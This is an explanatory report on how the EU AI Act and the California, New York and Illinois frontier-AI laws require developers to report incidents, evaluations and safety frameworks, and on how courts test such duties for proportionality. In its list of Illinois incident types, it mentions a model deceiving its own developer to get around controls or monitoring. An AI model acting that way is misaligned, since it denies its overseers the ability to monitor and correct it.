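# Mandatory reporting by AI developers: legal tests of justification and the evidence on what regulators need

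## What must AI developers report today, and to whom?

Mandatory reporting laws require the companies that train the most capable AI models to give public authorities information about those models or to publish it. The information ranges from accident reports and safety tests to the electricity used in a training run. The European Union wrote these duties into its AI Act in 2024, and California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. As of December 2026, only the European and Californian rules are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

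The United States has no federal statute of this kind. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have required developers to report to the department every quarter. The Trump administration has since turned against state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026.

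### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), policymakers use the term for the few general models that might cause exceptional harm, such as a large number of deaths or a billion dollars in losses. If legislators define the term too broadly, they burden the developers of harmless models.

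Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is before testing it, so legislators use something they can count, the amount of computation used in training. A compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties apply. It refers to the total number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication, not the speed of the machine. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need almost four months to reach 10^25 operations and a little over three years to reach 10^26.

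The three American states all set their threshold at 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer applies to an existing model. The EU presumes that its heavier duties apply above 10^25 operations, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also apply them to a smaller model or exempt a larger one.

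The factor of ten matters in practice. Using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both figures are probably too low, because companies rarely publish their training computation, so Epoch can list only the models it can estimate, and because the count leaves out everything released since.

The states also set a size threshold. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

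### Four channels

Two of the four ways information reaches a government are reporting duties, which are legal obligations to give information to a public authority without being asked. The first kind applies on a schedule. California, for example, requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of the catastrophic risks from using their own models inside the company. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable timetable. The second kind applies after an event, such as a death or the theft of a model.

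A public disclosure duty requires the company to publish information, usually on its own website, so the authority sees the same information as journalists and competitors. A request for information is an authority's demand that a named company answer questions or produce documents.

European law requires companies to hand over much of the information it covers only when an authority asks for it. They must still write the documents and keep them current, which is nearly all the work of reporting, but nobody outside the company sees them before a request.

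### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, a category that starts at roughly 10^23 operations used in training. Each provider must draw up technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex XI, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method, the origin and selection of the training data, the computation and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also adopt a copyright policy, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model belongs to the upper tier.

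That upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under Article 55 the provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The second part of Annex XI adds the results of safety evaluations to the file the provider keeps ready.

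These articles are short, and the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter and say that Meta declined. The Code requires signatories to file several documents that the Act lets companies keep internal. They send the AI Office their safety framework, which sets out how they find and limit severe risks, within five business days of confirming it. They also send a report on each new model's risks and evaluations, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They publish summaries of both only so far as that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

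A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance some other way. According to the Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, such a company may face more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about what it does. Signing may therefore reduce these requests, but it commits the company to regular filings.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI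 systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not move the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Formal requests may stay rare for a while, because the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues", in effect structured conversations with the company, as its preferred first tool. An unsatisfactory dialogue can lead to a formal request, and the company can be fined for a wrong or missing answer.

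### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Kodama and Chen point out that breaking a published commitment is itself a violation, so each company partly writes the rules it must follow. When they release a model, large developers must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers publish a less detailed report with basics such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company.

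SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. However, its penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it replaced the whole text and brought it close to the California law, as *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows. Of the remaining differences, Kodama and Chen single out New York's shorter deadline for incident reports and its requirement for more detailed frameworks.

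Reports go to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It opened a registration portal in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

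Illinois went furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, takes most of its wording from California's law but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. When the governor signed it, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that no other state requires this. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the fines match New York's. Large developers must also file an annual statement of their owners and contact persons, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is late, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme.

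Illinois's requirements for incident reports, release reports and the annual statement begin on 1 January 2027, and those for the published framework and audits begin a year later. During 2027, a large developer's release reports must therefore summarise risk assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This will make little difference to companies already bound by California's law.

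The state may learn less from the audit than one would expect. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends the same copy to the agency and the attorney general. If either asks for the report, the statute grants access "with redactions". The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

Joseph Dunne of George Washington University writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated. They are similar enough that a company can use one framework and one release report, with adjustments, in all three states. Illinois also accepts a system card, the safety document that leading laboratories already publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

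### What counts as an incident

State and European rules differ most in what a company has to report when something goes wrong. The state definitions are narrow. In the Illinois text, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event;
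- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without anyone being hurt or anything being destroyed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a laboratory's best model and nobody came to harm, the developer would not have to file an incident report with Illinois. Under the European Code, the same theft is a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report to the AI Office. The European list also covers serious harm to a single person, fundamental rights, property and the environment.

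The deadlines run from two to fifteen days under the Code, depending on the harm, against fifteen days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. (CSIS gives fifteen days for Illinois, but the enacted text has 72 hours.)

Illinois exempts AI developers' incident reports from its freedom of information law, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The public in Illinois will instead get a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incident information, with the first due by January 2029.

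### The duties item by item

In the table, "filed" means that the company sends the information to an authority without being asked, and "held" means that it keeps the information ready until an authority asks for it.

| Item | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, from 2027) | Illinois (SB 315, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Filed with the AI Office (10^25 tier) | Filed with the Office of Emergency Services | Filed with DIGIT | Filed with the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
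| Evaluation results at release | Held under the Act; filed by Code signatories | Summary published by large developers | Summary published by large developers | Summary published by large developers |
| Safety framework | Not required by name in the Act; filed by Code signatories | Published by large developers | Published by large developers | Published by large developers from 2028, with a yearly audit |
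| Computing power | Crossing 10^25 filed; amount held | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Energy | Held | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Training data | Summary published; details held | Not required by SB 53; a separate law, AB 2013, requires a published summary | Not required | Not required |

In all three US states, the amount of computation used in training determines whether a company has any obligations, yet no company has to report that amount. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and the state has to notice any error. Registration in New York and Illinois will at least produce a public list of the large developers that believe they qualify.

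Energy and computing power each appear in only one column. The company keeps the information about both on file. Whether it has ever informed a decision depends on whether the AI Office has asked for it and what the office did with it.

### Why each item needs a reason

Engineers and lawyers have to prepare each of these items, auditors charge for checking it, and publishing it can reveal more to a rival or an attacker than the company would like. Illinois and New York address this last problem by letting developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they explain the redaction and keep the original for five years.

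Penalties also differ widely. A company with $20 billion in turnover faces up to $600 million for a breach in Europe and up to $1 million for a first breach in any of the three states.

The usual defence of these laws is general. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state acts, presents mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure rather than prescribing conduct, but it doesn't help decide whether a regulator should have the energy figure, the quarterly risk summary, or the name of every shareholder with 5%.

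Courts and reviewers assess reporting duties item by item. A company that objects to a European duty can ask a court whether it goes further than its purpose requires. In the United States, a company can argue that a state has unlawfully forced it to speak, and the federal task force makes a challenge to the state acts a real possibility. Federal agencies must also show that they can use the information they collect. A duty can pass all these tests and still be a poor one. For example, an energy estimate may be lawful to demand and easy to produce but change no decision about safety. An incident report may be worth requiring even if it takes a company's best people away from an emergency, provided the recipient can act on it.

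## What does a proportionality test ask of a reporting duty?

A company that objects to a European reporting duty can argue that the authority could get what it needs with less burden on the company, or that the information is not worth the burden. Judges assess both arguments with the proportionality test, under which a measure must help achieve a legitimate aim, go no further than needed, and not impose a burden that outweighs its benefits.

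EU law sets out the proportionality principle in two places. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies to the Union's own action, which "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets conditions on laws that limit the rights of people and companies. Legislation must provide for the limit, which must leave the core of the right (its "essence") intact. The limit must also be necessary and genuinely serve the rights of others or a public interest that the Union recognises.

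The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the principle before either text existed. Lawyers usually cite *Fedesa* (C-331/88), a 1990 case in which makers of veterinary medicines challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. The court held that a ban must be appropriate and necessary for its legitimate aims, that lawmakers with several workable options must choose the least onerous, and that the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aims. The manufacturers had argued that Europe could calm worried consumers with information and advice instead of a ban. They lost, but their argument shows why reporting duties start from a fairly strong position, since opponents of a ban often propose a duty to inform as the milder measure.

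### The stages, one at a time

In a proportionality test of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, for example, judges first ask what the duty is for and whether EU law recognises that purpose. Public safety and consumer protection both qualify, so companies seldom win on this point. The way judges describe the purpose still matters, because they measure the duty against that description at every later stage.

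The next step is suitability, meaning whether the duty can contribute to its aim, and the bar is low. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court, which hears companies' challenges before they can reach the Court of Justice, accepted that a public register of online advertisements "may" limit the spread of illegal content. It did not ask for evidence that any register had done so. An incident-reporting duty could therefore pass this step even if no official had yet acted on a report.

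At the necessity stage, judges ask whether a less burdensome measure would work as well. In *Orde van Vlaamse Balies v Vlaamse Regering* (2022), a case that Belgian lawyers brought about tax reporting, the Court of Justice defined a measure as necessary if its aim "could not reasonably be achieved in an equally effective manner" by means that do less harm to the right. An AI developer might offer to keep a log of incidents and show it on request instead of reporting them. This would be less work, but it would not be equally effective, because officials cannot ask about an accident they have never heard of.

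Last, judges balance the seriousness of the interference against the importance of the aim. A duty can fail this step even if no milder duty would achieve the aim. Suppose a law made every laboratory staff a reporting desk day and night so that officials learned of trivial faults an hour sooner. No lighter duty would save that hour, but the benefit would be too small to justify the burden.

The UK Supreme Court splits the test in much the same way. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, from 2013, concerned a Treasury order that forbade British financial firms to deal with an Iranian bank. Lord Sumption put four questions:

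1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

In the same case Lord Reed added that an alternative counts only if it would not "unacceptably" compromise the aim. In theory this is slightly more favourable to the challenger than the EU wording, since a British judge can accept an alternative that works a little less well. The Treasury lost because it had singled out one bank over a risk that Iranian banks in general posed. A reporting duty that covered one AI laboratory but not comparable ones would be open to the same objection.

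### How closely judges look

The stages stay the same from case to case, but judges apply them with very different strictness, and this often settles the result.

Where lawmakers make political, economic and social choices, EU judges strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. *Fedesa* applied that standard to farming, and the General Court applied it to Amazon's complaint about the cost of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A law does not breach the freedom to conduct a business, protected by Article 16 of the Charter, merely because lawmakers could have chosen something less restrictive. The necessity stage of the test, which looks for less restrictive alternatives, therefore offers very little help to a company that complains about cost alone. The General Court also held that lawmakers do not always need an impact assessment, and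 that an over-optimistic one does not by itself make the law disproportionate. An AI developer would therefore not win solely by proving that EU lawmakers had underestimated its compliance costs.

Courts examine interference with privacy more closely. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice explained that how far lawmakers' discretion is limited depends on the field, the right at stake, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. A serious intrusion into private life must stay within what is "strictly necessary". *The Court of Justice and the Data Retention Directive*, an academic commentary on the ruling, credits it with introducing strict scrutiny of EU laws that seriously interfere with important Charter rights.

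Companies can also invoke the right to private life in Article 7 of the Charter, because European judges read it to include commercial activity. The General Court held that making a company disclose possibly confidential information interferes with that right. It therefore tested Amazon's advertising register for strict necessity as well, while noting that authorities may intrude further into business than into a person's home life. The same duty can thus face two standards in one lawsuit. An AI developer's lawyers would do better to stress the confidentiality of its test results than the staff cost of reporting them.

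### Publishing who gets money and who owns what

EU rules once required national authorities to publish, on a searchable website, the name and municipality of everyone who received farm subsidies and the exact sum each was paid. A farming partnership and a farmer in the German state of Hesse challenged this in *Volker und Markus Schecke GbR v Land Hessen* (2010). The Court of Justice accepted the aim of letting taxpayers see where public money went and agreed that publication served it.

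The rules failed the necessity test because the EU institutions had not considered milder versions, such as publishing names according to how long, how often or how much people had received. The judges did not rule out every published list, so the problem was as much the institutions' failure to examine alternatives as the content of the rules. They struck down the rules only for individuals and upheld publication for companies, partly because checking whether each company's name identified a person would have placed an unreasonable burden on authorities.

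The court decided a similar case from Luxembourg, *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers*, in 2022. EU anti-money-laundering law requires companies to register their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, and a 2018 directive opened those registers to the public. The owner of a property company tried to keep their entry private, as did a separate company, Sovim. Lawmakers wanted to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and they argued in the directive's preamble that the press and civil society would help by scrutinising the data.

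The judges accepted the aim and agreed that open registers could serve it, but found that public access went beyond what was strictly necessary. Under the earlier rule, people had to show a legitimate interest before they could see an entry. The European Commission had found "legitimate interest" hard to define, but the judges did not think this justified opening the registers to everyone, especially as journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering already had such an interest. The directive also failed at the balancing stage. According to The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a 'setback' in fight against crime* (2022), the court found that the more serious intrusion brought no added benefit against crime. Luxembourg has since limited its register to authorities, professionals with anti-money-laundering duties and people who can show a legitimate interest.

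The ruling limits the use of transparency to justify a public disclosure duty. The Council of the EU had invoked transparency as an aim in its own right. The judges replied that the treaties' principle of transparency concerns public institutions and could not justify publishing information about private owners. The principle did apply to farm subsidies, because that money was public. A lawmaker who makes AI developers publish information would therefore be wise to name a goal beyond openness, such as preventing accidents, even though company data gets less protection than personal data. If the EU copied Illinois's annual statement of owners and published the individuals' names, that would conflict with this judgment.

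### Keeping records in case the police ask

A duty can fail the test even if nothing is published. The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years, so that national authorities could consult them to fight serious crime. The Court of Justice found the duty suitable for that aim. It also found that the duty left the essence of privacy intact, because the companies did not store what people had said.

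The EU's Data Retention Directive failed the test of strict necessity. According to LexBlog's *CJEU annuls Data Retention Directive* (2014), the duty covered practically the whole EU population, including people with no link to crime, and had too few safeguards for the stored data. The directive set no clear limits on who could see the records and did not require a court or independent body to approve access.

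This broadly resembles the AI Act's documentation duty, under which the company keeps a file and hands it over when the AI Office asks. But a file on a model's architecture and computing power contains nothing about anyone's friends or movements, so an AI developer could not expect equally strict review. The ruling on safeguards applies more readily, because a store of sensitive technical information also needs rules on access and security.

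### Filing tax schemes

The closest European parallel to a reporting duty for AI developers may be the one for tax advisers. Since 2018 EU law has required anyone who designs, markets or helps with a potentially aggressive cross-border tax arrangement to file its details with the tax authorities within 30 days. For ready-made schemes, the adviser must also update the information every three months. Lawyers bound by professional secrecy could get a waiver, but they then had to tell the other advisers involved that the duty to report fell on them.

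The Belgian lawyers challenged the notices to other advisers, which revealed that a client had consulted a particular lawyer. The other advisers then had to report that lawyer's identity to the authorities. The Court of Justice accepted that fighting tax avoidance was a legitimate aim and that the notices could contribute to it. It also found that the notices left the essence of the right intact, because the lawyer did not disclose the content of the advice.

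The notices failed the strict necessity test because they added almost nothing. Every other adviser already had to file unless they could prove that someone else had filed the same information. The lawyer still had to inform the client, and tax authorities that wanted more could question the taxpayer or open an audit. In AI law, too, a reporting duty becomes hard to defend once the same office reliably gets the same information by another route.

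Associations of lawyers and tax advisers challenged the main filing duty in a second Belgian case. In July 2024 the Court of Justice upheld it as a proportionate and justified interference with private life, according to the court's press release *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024). The court also rejected the claim that the directive's terms were too vague, which suggests that AI developers may struggle to challenge terms such as "serious incident" or "systemic risk" on that ground.

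### Amazon's advertising register

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for an independent audit, give vetted researchers access to data and keep a public register of advertisements. The register shows each advertisement, on whose behalf it ran, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. When the Commission designated Amazon's store as one of these platforms, Amazon asked the General Court to annul the decision, arguing that the duties were unlawful.

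Amazon proposed several milder alternatives, including opening the advertising register only to researchers and authorities. The General Court rejected this as less effective, because the register was meant to inform consumers about the advertisements they see and to let the media and consumer groups check them. Amazon also proposed that the Commission judge each platform by its social and economic effects instead of its number of users. That would have been slower and costlier for the Commission, and the judges counted this against the proposal. A developer who wants the AI Office to replace the compute threshold with an individual assessment of each model would face the same objection.

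Amazon claimed significant burdens but did not estimate what the changes to its computer systems would cost. Its economic study relied on work from 1953 to argue that the register would help competitors. The judges observed that the register left out how successful an advertisement had been, the information Amazon called most sensitive, and that advertising made up only 7% of Amazon's revenue. The duties passed both the lenient test for business freedom and the strict test for confidentiality.

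A judge suspended the register in September 2023 while the case ran, as Agence Europe reported, and the Vice-President of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in March 2024. Both sides have appealed against the final judgment. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission, although it won, objects that the judges should not have let Amazon raise some of its arguments. If the Commission succeeds, companies, including AI developers, may have to wait until it enforces a particular duty before they can contest that duty in court.

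### Who has to see the information?

| Duty | Who receives the information | Result | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies to individuals | Everyone | Struck down | Necessity |
| Farm subsidies to companies | Everyone | Upheld | |
| Phone and internet records | National authorities, on request | Struck down | Necessity |
| Owners of companies | Everyone | Struck down | Necessity and balancing |
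| Tax schemes: the filing duty | Tax authorities | Upheld | |
| Tax schemes: lawyers' notices | Other advisers, then tax authorities | Struck down | Necessity |
| Online advertisements | Everyone | Upheld, under appeal | |

A duty to file information with an authority is usually easier to defend than a duty to publish it, though two of the four publication duties in the table survived. Both mainly concerned business information. Publication makes any intrusion more serious, and it lets the challenger point to an obvious milder alternative, which is to tell only the authority. That alternative fails when the aim depends on people outside government using the information.

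The AI Act's summary of training content probably needs to be public, because copyright holders need it to find out whether a developer used their work, and a report sent only to the AI Office would not help them. The case for publishing a detailed account of how a model behaved in dangerous-capability tests is weaker, because the people best placed to act on the details are officials and a small number of specialists.

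### A worked example: protecting model weights

Suppose the EU required frontier developers to describe every year how they protect their models' weights. They would have to state where the copies are, who can access them, what would stop a disloyal employee and how the last simulated break-in went. Lawmakers could make developers file this description with the AI Office or publish it.

Filing would have a legitimate aim, since a stolen model could endanger the public. It would also be suitable, because the AI Office could spot a laboratory whose defences lagged behind the others and order it to improve them. Necessity is harder to show, because a company could propose that officials read the description on its premises instead. That would avoid creating a single archive of every laboratory's defences, which would attract the spies the duty is meant to keep out. The AI Office could answer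 that it needs the descriptions side by side to compare them, and that on-site inspections take time and staff. After the Amazon ruling, a court would give that answer some weight. Filing would very probably survive the lenient standard. It would have a good chance under the strict one if the law also fixed who may open the archive and how the office must protect it.

A duty to publish would run into difficulty much earlier in the test. A full description would show thieves where to look, so the duty would partly defeat its own aim and might fail even the lenient standard for economic choices. Publication might have some benefit, because outside experts could find weaknesses and embarrassment could push careless laboratories to improve. But a published summary without the operational details would create most of the same pressure, and the AI Office could read the rest, so publishing the details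 fails at necessity. If the description also named the employees with access, they would have their own privacy claim, stronger than the company's. New York and Illinois allow security redactions, which in effect limits publication to a summary.

### Weighing things that share no scale

Critics mostly object to balancing. Public safety and commercial secrecy have no common unit, so it is unclear what a judge is doing when she says that one outweighs the other. In 1988, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared a different balancing test to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued more broadly in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that talk of weights lets judges avoid the moral reasoning they ought to do in the open.

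The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave the standard reply, which is that judges don't compare safety with secrecy directly. They grade how serious the loss to one side is and how important the gain to the other is, both from the standpoint of the constitution, and they can use the same rough grades of light, moderate and serious for each. His example is an information duty. Making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes lightly with their business, while a total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference. The health reasons for acting are weighty, so few people would doubt that the warnings pass.

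The reply works well when the two sides receive different grades. When both are graded serious, the scale does not settle the case, and Alexy accepts that the choice then belongs to the lawmaker. This has so far been a smaller problem for reporting duties than the criticism suggests, because judges have mostly decided these cases at the necessity stage. The company-ownership registers also failed at balancing, but they had already failed at necessity.

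The necessity test also involves a value judgment, though, because the result depends on how the aim is described. If the advertising register exists to help regulators, a private copy is enough, but if it exists to help consumers, it must be published. At the hearing in the Belgian lawyers' case, the Commission tried to defend the notices by adding a purpose, which was to help tax authorities check whether lawyers were abusing professional secrecy. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because the directive existed to get tax schemes reported, not to police lawyers. Lawmakers who want a reporting duty on AI developers to survive should therefore state the purpose of each required item when they adopt the duty, since judges may not accept a better reason later.

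## How far can an authority go when it demands information from one company?

An authority sends a request for information to one named company, often because officials suspect a breach or cannot tell from the paperwork whether there was one. Amazon and the Belgian lawyers challenged rules that lawmakers had written for a whole industry, whereas a company that objects to a request usually accepts the law behind it and argues that officials applied it badly. In these cases, judges look at why the authority wants the information and whether it could help, and much less at how tedious it is to compile.

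### What the AI Act allows

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the provider must already keep. The Commission can also ask for additional information that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. The necessity condition applies only to this additional information. That makes sense, since a company has little ground to object to handing over documents that the law requires it to keep for this purpose.

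The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of every request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending it a request for information. This step is optional, so a company cannot refuse to answer because no dialogue took place. A dialogue can give the company a chance to narrow the questions and help officials learn which documents exist, so that they can ask for them precisely.

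Some requests start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, they alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods. The panel cannot demand information from a company directly, so it must send the Commission a "duly substantiated" request. The Commission may act on the request only where access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks.

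The rule for the Commission's own requests does not include the word "proportionate", but EU courts apply proportionality to requests for information whether or not the legislation mentions it. The two kinds of request differ more in their purpose. The Commission's own requests must help it check whether a company complies with the Act, whereas the panel may want to understand a danger even if nobody suspects a breach. Lawmakers probably added the extra words because the panel's purpose is looser.

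### Access to the model itself

A company's answer to a request is still its own account, so Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do it. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, sets out how this is done.

Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission must specify in a formal decision the technical means, components, conditions and time limit for access. It may set minimum speeds so that a company cannot comply with a connection too slow for serious testing. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, but it can extend to source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the model's internal state while it runs. Testers can get every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what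 the testers did, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

According to the regulation's preamble, the duty to specify all this is meant to ensure proportionality. The duty doesn't rule out any type of access, but it gives the company a written decision to contest. Suppose the Commission wanted to know whether a model on sale gives users instructions for making a nerve agent. Testers could find out by questioning the model through its ordinary interface, so a demand for the weights would look excessive. If the Commission wanted to know what the model could do after a thief had removed its safeguards, a demand for the weights would be much easier to justify.

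### What EU courts police

No court has ruled on Article 91. The best guide is competition law, because the regulation on the Commission's antitrust investigations sets almost the same requirements for a request. In antitrust cases the Commission can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, or adopt a binding decision enforced by fines.

The Commission suspected cement makers of fixing prices and dividing up markets. It inspected their premises in 2008 and 2009, sent the German producer HeidelbergCement several rounds of questions, and in 2011 ordered it to complete a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The Commission explained the order with a brief reference to import restrictions, market sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement and related products.

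In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the order because the Commission had described its purpose too vaguely. Whether a question is necessary depends on the purpose of the request, so neither the company nor a judge can check necessity if the purpose is vague. The Commission argued that investigators cannot describe in detail what they have not yet found. The judges accepted this as an excuse for vagueness early in an investigation, but the order came more than two years after the first inspections, when the Commission knew enough to be specific. They did not decide whether 94 pages was too much. The law firm Clifford Chance predicted in *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016) that the ruling would probably limit simple request letters as well.

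A year later, in 2017, the Commission sent the chipmaker Qualcomm a far more precise order. It suspected Qualcomm of selling chipsets below cost to drive out a small rival, Icera, and the order named the three chipsets, the two customers and the dates. Qualcomm objected that the investigation was almost seven years old, that an outside firm stored the old records unsystematically, and that no law obliged Qualcomm to keep financial records for more than three and a half years.

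The General Court of the European Union (2019) rejected Qualcomm's whole challenge to the Commission's request for information. It held that information is necessary if the Commission "may reasonably suppose" that it will help determine whether the infringement took place. A heavy workload does not by itself make a request disproportionate, since judges weigh the work against the needs of the investigation. Qualcomm had itself criticised the Commission's price calculations, so the Commission had good reason to seek better data. The Commission could also require Qualcomm to gather and organise information, not just hand over existing papers. But the court said the Commission may not demand information about a document it already has. Qualcomm's appeal failed in 2021.

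In 2020 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over all documents handled by three managers that contained certain phrases, and threatened a fine of €8 million a day. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023), the search terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down". Meta objected that searching for such common phrases would capture irrelevant documents and breach employees' privacy.

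The General Court dismissed the case. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), Meta had not shown that the search terms went beyond what was necessary, or that a virtual data room, a secure online space for examining sensitive documents, gave too little protection. Suing still helped Meta, because the Commission set up the data room only after a judge had partly suspended the original order.

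Meta appealed, arguing, among other things, that companies facing a document request lack the safeguards they would have during an inspection (grounds of appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). In February 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice before it decides, recommended rejecting the appeals (court press release, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta*, 2026). The judges often follow such advice but do not have to.

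If EU judges treat the AI Office in the same way, it could probably demand every message in which a laboratory's safety managers used the word "sandbox", provided it named the incident it was investigating and protected private messages. A request for "all information relevant to safety" would be much harder to defend, especially after months of correspondence. Competition law also protects companies against self-incrimination. Since the 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit a breach. The AI Office could therefore ask when a laboratory last updated its risk assessment, but probably not whether that assessment broke the law.

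A company that challenges a demand for information in court generally has to answer it before the court rules. Qualcomm faced a penalty of €580,000 for each day of delay and sent its last answers on 30 June 2017. Twelve days later, a judge refused to suspend the order, and the judgment came in April 2019. HeidelbergCement won its case almost five years after the Commission's order.

### The American standard

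US courts expect less explanation from the authority. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered salt producers to file detailed reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order against price-fixing. The producers called this a fishing expedition, but Justice Robert Jackson wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency can investigate on suspicion alone, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

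Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". Jackson said that even a request prompted by "official curiosity" could be legitimate. The cement questionnaire would probably have passed, because a US agency doesn't need a precise suspicion. But Jackson accepted that a demand could be so sweeping and so unrelated to the inquiry that it exceeded the agency's power. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the court held that the tax authority must have a legitimate purpose and must not already possess the information, which is close to the EU rule in *Qualcomm*.

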